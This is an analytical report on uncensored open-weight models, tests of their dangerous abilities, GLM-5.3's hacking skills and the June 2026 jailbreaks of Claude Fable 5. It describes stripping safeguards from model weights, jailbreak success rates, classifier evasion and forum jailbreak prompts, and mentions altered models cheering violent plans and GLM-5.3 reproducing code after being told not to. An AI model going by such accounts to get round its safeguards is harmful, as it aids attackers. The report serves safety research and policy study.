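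Plenty of uncensored models existed by mid-2025, but developers who wanted one began using them in large numbers only once installation became easy, so difficult installation had been limiting their use. An application needs only one model that works, even when the supply of originals nearly quadruples. Heretic matters more when a company releases a much stronger base model, because someone can publish an uncensored version within hours and users no longer depend on a few specialists to make one.

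The timing suggests that Ollama caused the growth but doesn't prove it. AI coding tools improved a great deal in 2025, which made small applications of every kind easier to write. If the number of applications built on ordinary models grew just as fast over the same months, the increase would be weak evidence of anything specific to uncensored models.

### What the applications are for

General-purpose chatbots are the largest group of applications, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Erotic role-play and storytelling account for 92 applications, about 6%, and most of the rest are coding aids and other specialised tools.

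10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The malicious category covers software for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the missing safeguards. There was no harmless category, so a program that summarises documents with Dolphin counts as ambiguous. That label is accurate in that any general-purpose tool can be misused, but it makes the 75% look more harmful than the evidence supports.

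The 25% figure is uncertain because GPT-5 classified every application in a single pass and no human checked a sample for errors. The search may also have overrepresented hacking tools, because people who advertise them are likely to use the words that the researchers searched for, whereas someone who picks Dolphin for an ordinary purpose may not mention that it is uncensored. On the other hand, 10a Labs looked only at public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, and a criminal who writes a tool for personal use has no reason to publish it. GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per search also hid some applications in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

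Even if the 25% figure is correct, it measures the share of software projects, not how much they are used. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), an average of seven each, so most of them probably have few users. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. Police records and threat reports are better evidence than a count of repositories for whether any of these tools contributed to crimes.

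### What an 80% compliance rate means

Sokhansanj tested how far 20 modified models and five unmodified ones would comply with harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them into a set of 50, almost all of them plain requests without jailbreak tricks. GPT-5 judged each response. To check its judgements, Sokhansanj labelled 300 of the responses, and GPT-5 agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them.

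The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.) The gap is probably a little wider than these averages suggest, because one of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek one, already complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Compliance rose most on the requests that companies had trained their models hardest to refuse. For direct requests for harmful instructions, it went from nearly zero to over 75%. It rose least for requests for prejudiced material, perhaps because the people who modify models don't prioritize them.

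This is good evidence that the modifications work. On average, though, the altered models still failed to comply a fifth of the time, so "uncensored" is a matter of degree. Most of those failures were refusals, but nonsense and technical errors made up about 3% of all responses.

GPT-5 judged only whether a model had gone along with the request, fully or in part, so the result is not evidence about what the models can do. Nobody followed the models' instructions to see whether they worked, or asked an expert to check them. Many of the requests hardly tested ability, because almost any language model can fulfill them once it stops refusing. More than a quarter concerned Chinese rules, and some of these asked for political speech that is legal in most democracies. Other requests asked for insults or prejudiced arguments.

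Sokhansanj's results on model size also suggest that compliance rates reflect willingness to answer rather than ability. Models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion, even though a larger model of the same generation usually knows more and reasons better. Willingness depends on how well somebody removed the refusals, which has little to do with size.

Sokhansanj concludes that a malicious user can remove a model's safeguards without losing any capability. The study's evidence is that only 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsensical. That rules out severe damage to the models but not a small loss of skill, because a fluent answer can still be wrong. Detecting a small loss would require testing the models before and after the change on problems that have right answers.

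The 80% average compliance may also be too high or too low for the models that people usually download, because Sokhansanj favoured the larger and more recent models in each family. All 20 models tested had at least 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the full survey was about 8 billion.

### Venice.ai's Dolphin

Hobbyists and companies use one another's work, and Venice.ai is the clearest example. According to 10a Labs, the company sells access to 144 AI models through its own servers. Many are ordinary models from large developers, and some are openly uncensored. Venice commissioned the creator of Dolphin to make one of the uncensored models from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice says this model refuses 2.2% of requests.

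The model then spread through the same channels as hobbyists' models. Community redistributors, including two of the three largest, published 73 repackaged copies. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either this model or Venice's paid service. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

Venice, an American company, also sells access to a model altered with Heretic, a hobbyist's free program that removes refusals. A Chinese company trained the original model.

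A model made on commission counts here as a company's work, even if its maker started as a hobbyist. 10a Labs' totals don't separate out such models, so they are an upper limit on how many of the models it found came from independent actors. The overcount is probably small. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to language models, was uncensored, so most people who wanted an uncensored model still had to download one.

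Paid access expands who can use these models more than it adds new ones. Customers don't need a graphics card or have to install anything, and they can use models too large to fit on a home computer.

### Why people make them

Most producers publish one model and explain little, but a few have given their reasons at length. In a May 2023 essay, Hartford argued that the refusals in models trained on ChatGPT's answers reflected the outlook of one American company, and that people with other cultures and politics should be able to have their own models. Hartford also argued that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a vicious character, and that a computer should do what its owner asks. Finally, Hartford wrote that anyone who wants to give a model different values needs to start from one without OpenAI's.

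Weidmann's case for Heretic is more about power. In the NPR article that WYSU carried, Weidmann said that a handful of companies decide what AI may and may not say, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". If only the powerful have unrestricted models, Weidmann expects the existing power structures to become permanent. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available even if hosting sites start removing models made with it. Weidmann thinks criminal use doesn't change the argument, because an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals just turns the model into "an answering machine".

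Heretic does very little to reduce the concentration of power in AI companies. The worry about that power is reasonable, because companies set the rules for their models with little outside input and can run versions without those rules themselves. But Heretic works only on models whose weights are public, and the companies decide which weights to release. They keep their strongest models to themselves, along with the computing power to train the next ones. Heretic's users gain freedom from the rules on a weaker model, which may be worth having.

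Some users want uncensored models for less ambitious reasons. They complain about chatbots that refuse harmless requests, and the many chat and role-play applications suggest that plenty of people want a model for conversation or fiction that won't lecture them. Sokhansanj proposes giving users models whose values they can adjust, so that they feel less need for a fully uncensored one. This could reduce demand if most users mainly object to unnecessary refusals, but it wouldn't reduce demand from those who want answers that a responsible developer would refuse to give under any settings.

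Models without safeguards also have professional uses. Schwartz said in the same NPR article on WYSU's site that they help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

Hunter is nonetheless among the people most concerned about these models. NCITE demonstrated some of them to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. There is anecdotal evidence that extremists are interested in them. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. Some altered models respond to a violent plan with cheerful enthusiasm. This troubles Hunter more than the information they provide, because of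 the effect it could have on a person who has nobody else to talk to.

Weidmann's comparison with a search engine doesn't address this concern, because a search engine can return a page about explosives but doesn't tell the user that the plan is a great idea. Still, Hunter's evidence comes from demonstrations, and the problem isn't confined to altered models. Parents have accused popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, of encouraging children to harm themselves. A useful test would compare the original and altered versions of the same model over long conversations with a simulated user who is drifting towards violence. A test like Sokhansanj's can't detect such influence because it scores one reply to one request.

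## Tests of dangerous ability in open models without safeguards

Sokhansanj's test measured only whether altered models would answer harmful requests, not whether their answers were good enough to be dangerous. A few months earlier, in July 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI security, had published a way to measure willingness and knowledge together. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with and without their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

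### Knowledge times willingness

Dombrowski and colleagues measured two things separately instead of using the obvious test, which would give a model realistic dangerous requests and compare its answers with an expert's. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers.

For knowledge, they used WMDP, a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but they cover subjects that someone planning an attack would need to understand. For willingness, they wrote 1,111 openly harmful requests with the help of a language model, and used another model to judge whether each reply complied. They then multiplied the two scores:

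effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × compliance rate

The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when the safeguards are gone. It grew with model size.

The formula helps to explain why. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises a model's compliance rate from *c*₀ to *c*₁ and leaves its knowledge score, *a*, unchanged. The gap is then *a* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀). Whoever removes the safeguards affects only the part in brackets, while *a* comes from the developer's training run.

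| Invented model | Knowledge score | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 10% | 90% | 24 points |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 90% | 64 points |

The modifier made the same change to both models, exposing ability that the base models already had. The large model's gap is 40 points wider only because its developer trained more knowledge into it.

The measure probably understates how steeply the danger rises with model size. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing. With the compliance rates in the table, it would have a safety gap of 20 points. After a standard correction for guessing, the small model's gap falls from 24 points to about 5, while the large model's falls only from 64 to about 59.

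Multiplying the scores also assumes that a model is as reliable on the dangerous requests it answers as on the exam. This may well overstate its reliability, since picking the right answer out of four is easier than writing instructions that work. So the safety gap is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much any one of them would help an attacker.

Developers had mostly not measured this ability before releasing their models. Dombrowski and colleagues looked for public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous ability with the safeguards defeated, and found none. Meta mentioned risk evaluations but gave no methods or results, Alibaba reported a brief safety check on topics such as fraud and pornography, and DeepSeek reported nothing.

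A developer could skip such tests if its safeguards were hard to remove, but nobody seems to have released a model like that. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that in 2026 a team led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and was able to tamper with all of them. Saad Hossain, who led the study, concluded that current defences can't guarantee that a model stays safe when someone chooses to modify it. FAR.AI took part in both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first, though it covers many more models. The 21 models aren't equally dangerous after tampering, because they don't all contain the same knowledge.

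### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a deliberately dangerous version to test how much harm the model could enable. The team, led by Eric Wallace, removed the model's refusals and also tried to make it better at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might.

The altered gpt-oss didn't match o3, which was reassuring because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which the company's rules call for stronger safeguards. The altered model might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't advance the state of the art among them by much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

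This kind of test is useful because it sets a rough upper limit on how dangerous a hobbyist could make the model. If a company with plenty of computing power and expertise can't make its model very dangerous, a hobbyist with one graphics card probably can't either. But the limit is reliable only if the company tried hard, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The limit can also rise after release as other people write better agent software for the same weights.

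Newer models have made the gpt-oss result obsolete. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. Someone looking for a model to misuse now has little reason to start from gpt-oss, so its low ceiling no longer limits what they can do.

The most informative public tests now tend to come from outsiders after release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. That was too late to inform the decision to release them, though an assessment at that point can still warn defenders.

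### GLM-5.3 and a model that Anthropic held back

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to do safety work. The company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The developer therefore supplied the dangerous ability on purpose, presumably because it is also useful for defence.

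A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), which compares the model with their company's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help, and had given it only to trusted defenders. AISI also counted Mythos Preview's results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so it is a meaningful point of comparison. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind but no meaningful safeguards. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) sets out their results on two benchmarks.

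| Benchmark | What counts as success | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Binary Exploitation (100 tasks) | Full control over how an open-source program runs | 4% | 6% |

The first row matches the rounded figures of 12% and 14% in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

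These differences are too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. The difference on ExploitBench is 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the 410 attempts were independent. Repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The second benchmark has only 100 tasks, so a difference of two points there could easily be luck.

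Two older models, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, both scored zero on the second benchmark, which fits with CAISI's earlier judgement that they had similar hacking ability. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out two months after GLM-5.2 and succeeded on 4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute likewise found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Hobbyists had GLM-5.2's weights throughout those two months, but this improvement came from Z.ai's training.

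One of Anthropic's researchers also set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention. The eight hours of computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

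Those sessions are good evidence that the model can save an expert a lot of time. They don't show how much it would help a novice, because the people supervising it were professional security researchers who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result worked. Human trials are a better way to answer that question, and the best ones so far are in biology.

### What $4,400 buys

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone bluntly asks it to attack a critical system. Anthropic removed most of these refusals with about 2,200 hours of GPU time, at a cost of roughly $4,400. It estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and its score on science questions didn't drop.

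The science score partly fills a gap in Sokhansanj's study, which had no before-and-after test on questions with right answers. Questions about hacking would have been more convincing, since a model could keep its knowledge of chemistry but lose some of its skill with code.

A determined hobbyist could afford the $4,400 to remove the safeguards, and a small group could afford it easily. Training a model costs far more. Even for Llama 2, a much older and weaker model family, the computing cost about $6 million, more than 1,300 times as much. Most people who want an altered GLM-5.3 don't have to pay for the removal, because modified versions were online within days of its release.

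Running GLM-5.3 still takes data-centre hardware, so a user has to rent machines or pay someone who does. It is therefore harder to use than the models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that hobbyists usually alter. The hardware requirement is a fairly strong barrier for a teenager with a laptop, but a criminal group with some money could get past it without much difficulty.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to try to get GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world. A jailbreak that left the weights unchanged and cost almost nothing got past the model's safeguards 64% of the time. Altering the weights, which cost $4,400, raised that to 100%. The extra spending improved reliability more than access. An attacker who can try again after a refusal gains little from it, but it would matter more for a long automated attack that one refusal could interrupt.

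Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through simulated attacks on computer networks, and the model refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic's figure, a refusal rate above 90%, is for clearly harmful requests. Many hacking tasks are harder to classify because they look the same whether a criminal or a hired tester is asking. For such tasks, Z.ai's original release already gave people most of what the altered versions offer.

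None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Two of the three require a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so the result reflects keeping the weights private as much as how well Anthropic trains its models to refuse. The reason hardly matters to a would-be attacker, though. In 2025 an altered gpt-oss offered little that other open models didn't. But in September 2026 American companies limited their models with hacking skill comparable to GLM-5.3's to vetted users, so an outsider who used GLM-5.3 got hacking ability that was hard to get elsewhere.

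### A competitor's figures

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private. Its customers can switch to cheaper open models, and Anthropic ends its analysis by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and commercially convenient. Vonk also notes that the analysis leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay for safety work.

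In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't settle the matter, because both companies benefit from reporting a high score, Z.ai to make the model look good and the other company to make it look dangerous.

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, is a useful check, although a US agency isn't a neutral judge of Chinese technology. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date, but clearly behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best American result, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, against 44.4%.

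At first sight, 61.1% is hard to square with Anthropic's 12.2% on the same benchmark. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored every attempt. Taking the best of three can't explain the whole difference. With a 12.2% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is

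1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 32%

Most of the rest is presumably partial credit, so GLM-5.3 often got partway to a working exploit but completed one much less often. An attacker who can't finish an exploit by hand can only use a complete one.

The two assessments also disagree less than they seem to about how GLM-5.3 compares with American models. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the best of them. Anthropic found that it was roughly level with Mythos Preview, which was the leading American model when it came out four months before GLM-5.3, so the two results are consistent. Anthropic's finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was close to the best American models of September.

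GLM-5.3 was further behind in Irregular's tests. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate and not identical assessment. Irregular also found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after being told not to. This casts some doubt on every benchmark that uses known flaws, including ExploitBench, because a model might reproduce a published exploit instead of working one out. Memory can't explain the browser session, though, because the flaws there were new.

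GLM-5.3 scored high, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it in more than a month, and that this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because investigations of hacks often take longer than a month. Also, when attackers run a model on machines they control, no AI company has logs that would connect the model to the crime.

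### Models that never learned the material

Since the ability comes from the base model, a developer could try to build the model without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They work at the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and later became a non-profit institute.

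The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from an ordinary collection of text. For the others, it first filtered out documents that seemed to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

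The filtered models scored poorly on the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering remained effective more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards that the team tested.

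The effort an attacker would need is still modest by the standards of model training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack used about

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

This is a small fraction of the 4.5 × 10^20 that Nous Research may have used on its 2023 fine-tune of LLaMA. A hobbyist could therefore run a longer attack than any the team tried, and the experiment can't show how long the filtered models would resist it.

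Filtering means that a hobbyist has to add an ability to the model, not just remove a restriction. This takes much longer training, and the hobbyist also has to find the right text and check that the model has learned it correctly. Few of the people who publish one uncensored model and stop would go to that trouble, but one skilled person might, and could then publish the result for everyone else.

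O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But a filter based on words such as "pathogen" also removes a good deal of ordinary medicine and microbiology, and the team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. A hospital or a vaccine researcher might therefore notice a loss that tests of general knowledge don't detect.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information it gets after training, such as a scientific paper that a user pastes in or that the model finds with a search tool. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Filtering would have protected better in early 2023, when most hobbyists' models could read only a couple of thousand tokens and had no web access. Now an agent like OpenClaw can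 search for whatever its model doesn't know.

The user still needs access to the information and may need to know which documents matter. These requirements could stop many novices, who would otherwise rely on the model for knowledge they lack. They would do less to stop a trained biologist, who can find the papers and mainly wants help applying them.

The models in the experiment were also weak and small, at 6.9 billion parameters. The team stopped improving the unfiltered one when it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gets 25%. The experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in.

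Hacking would be harder to filter out than biology. Someone who understands how programs work and why they fail already knows much of how to attack them, so removing that material would probably make a model worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Filtering also depends on the developer wanting to remove the ability, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be better at hacking.

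## Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and who found them

Outsiders can't alter the weights of a model that its developer keeps private, so they need a jailbreak to make it do forbidden work. Finding one takes patience and ingenuity but no expensive hardware, which should suit independent actors. In June 2026, a well-known independent jailbreaker and a team at Amazon each reported getting past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within three days of its release. Amazon's report led the US government to force the model offline.

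### What the safeguards protected

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave the same model without the extra safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains how the company tries to stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. One program screens the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a *classifier*, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block the request. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

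Anthropic tested how often its models could write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had about ten times Opus 4.8's success rate on this task. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so, so the model may have done some of the work before it was blocked.

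### From release to recall

Within two days of the release, the independent jailbreaker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation.

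Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a real jailbreak. Some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, presumably because Opus 4.8 had taken over, and the others contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, which guard against the most dangerous uses. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers.

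Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. A model's refusals are one of its safeguards, so by the definition used here Pliny probably found a jailbreak, at least for the answers that came from Fable 5. But refusals were the weaker layer of safeguards, and Anthropic had built the stronger layer because it expected the weaker one to fail.

Amazon's researchers had meanwhile found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Late on Friday afternoon, the government sent Anthropic an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living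 in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Amazon's finding prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names it as the cause, and Axios and CyberScoop reported the same. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blamed Pliny's post instead, but offered no evidence that officials had acted on it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. That description fits Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, but not Pliny. The publicity around Pliny's claim may still have made officials more receptive when Amazon called.

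### Two accounts of the order

Sacks says the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had taken the report seriously.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had phoned at 1 p.m. on the Friday and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

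The government had a better argument than this exchange suggests. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Fable 5 was a Mythos model with filters in front of it, so a gap in those filters, unlike one in a weaker model's, might give users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials may also have had information they didn't publish. According to The Executive Brief, the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but the sources were unnamed and the evidence was unclear.

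On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

The government was right to worry if Amazon's jailbreak released abilities that only a Mythos model has. To test this, Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older and much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

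Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had only got the model to give the kind of help defenders need.

The test covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which may not have been everything the method could reach. Suppose a program has ten flaws that any good model can find and two that only Fable 5 can. If researchers get past the safeguards, find a few of the easy flaws and stop to write a report, a weaker model could match everything they found, even though their method might also have reached the two hard flaws. So the test is good evidence that Amazon demonstrated nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence that the method was harmless.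 Anthropic says the method was harmless because it unlocked only routine defensive work.

Anthropic had also made a finding like Amazon's more likely by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin makes the dangerous abilities harder to reach, but it also means there is more harmless behaviour that people can unblock and report as a jailbreak. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

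Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Four measures of severity

The argument in June was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and the scale covers only hacking.) Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores:

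- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. It scores highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
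- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted person reports in confidence can score zero.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been severe. One that did so today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Kapoor and colleagues' concept of marginal risk rests on the same reasoning.

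Anthropic hasn't published a rating for either of the June findings, but the public facts allow a rough one. Pliny's would probably be CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that the genuine Fable 5 answers contained only public information. The answers ranged widely, but only one of Pliny's four topics was cybersecurity, so their breadth adds little to the rating. Pliny described the methods as sophisticated, which suggests they weren't easy to use. The screenshots indicated that a jailbreak might exist but didn't give people a working one. The system prompt doesn't affect the rating, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself.

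Amazon's finding is harder to rate. It had some breadth, since it exposed several vulnerabilities. It was probably easy to use if, as Moussouris said, the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. Amazon took it privately to officials, which lowers its discoverability, but other people could stumble on a method that resembles everyday work. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain. In its test, Anthropic measured the gain at or near zero, which makes the finding CJS-0. Axios's sources said that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. If they were right, the finding would be serious because it was so easy to use.

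Anthropic's first measure is convenient for the company because it gives no weight to the finding that had just left it without its best public model for nearly three weeks. The measure is still sound, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that does what a free model will do anyway.

Adding the scores is more questionable, because expected harm is a product. A jailbreak that hardly helps anyone does little damage, however public and easy it is, but a sum could still rate it fairly high because of the other three measures. The rule about zero covers only the extreme case, and assessors may raise the final level but not lower it.

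### Forum prompts lose their force

In the first year after ChatGPT's release, independent people supplied most of the jailbreaks in use. *Do Anything Now* (Xinyue Shen, Zeyuan Chen and colleagues, 2023) eventually collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. The prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord, and 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer about 95% of forbidden questions. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, so someone with no skill could copy a prompt like it and use it for months.

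Copying attacks from online communities had become much less effective by 2025. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that 198 such attacks, gathered between January and May of that year, worked only a few per cent of the time when tested on nine commercial models.

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each prompt has a 3% chance of working and somebody tries 50 of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one works would be

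1 − (1 − 0.03)^50 ≈ 78%

The real chance is lower, because similar prompts tend to fail together and the company may notice an account that sends 50 of them.

Hall gives more recent numbers in an article published by the bounty firm 0DIN. The firm pays independent researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole catalogue of them against each new model.

Of the jailbreaks in the catalogue, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and only 11 on Fable 5.

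The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, but it would have to be much higher to change the trend. 0DIN sells a security scanner, so it benefits if people think models are still vulnerable, which makes the steep fall more believable.

According to Anthropic, another tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with harmful requests about hacking, and none worked. This doesn't contradict Hall, because Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to do, and they may have concerned subjects that Fable 5's classifiers don't cover.

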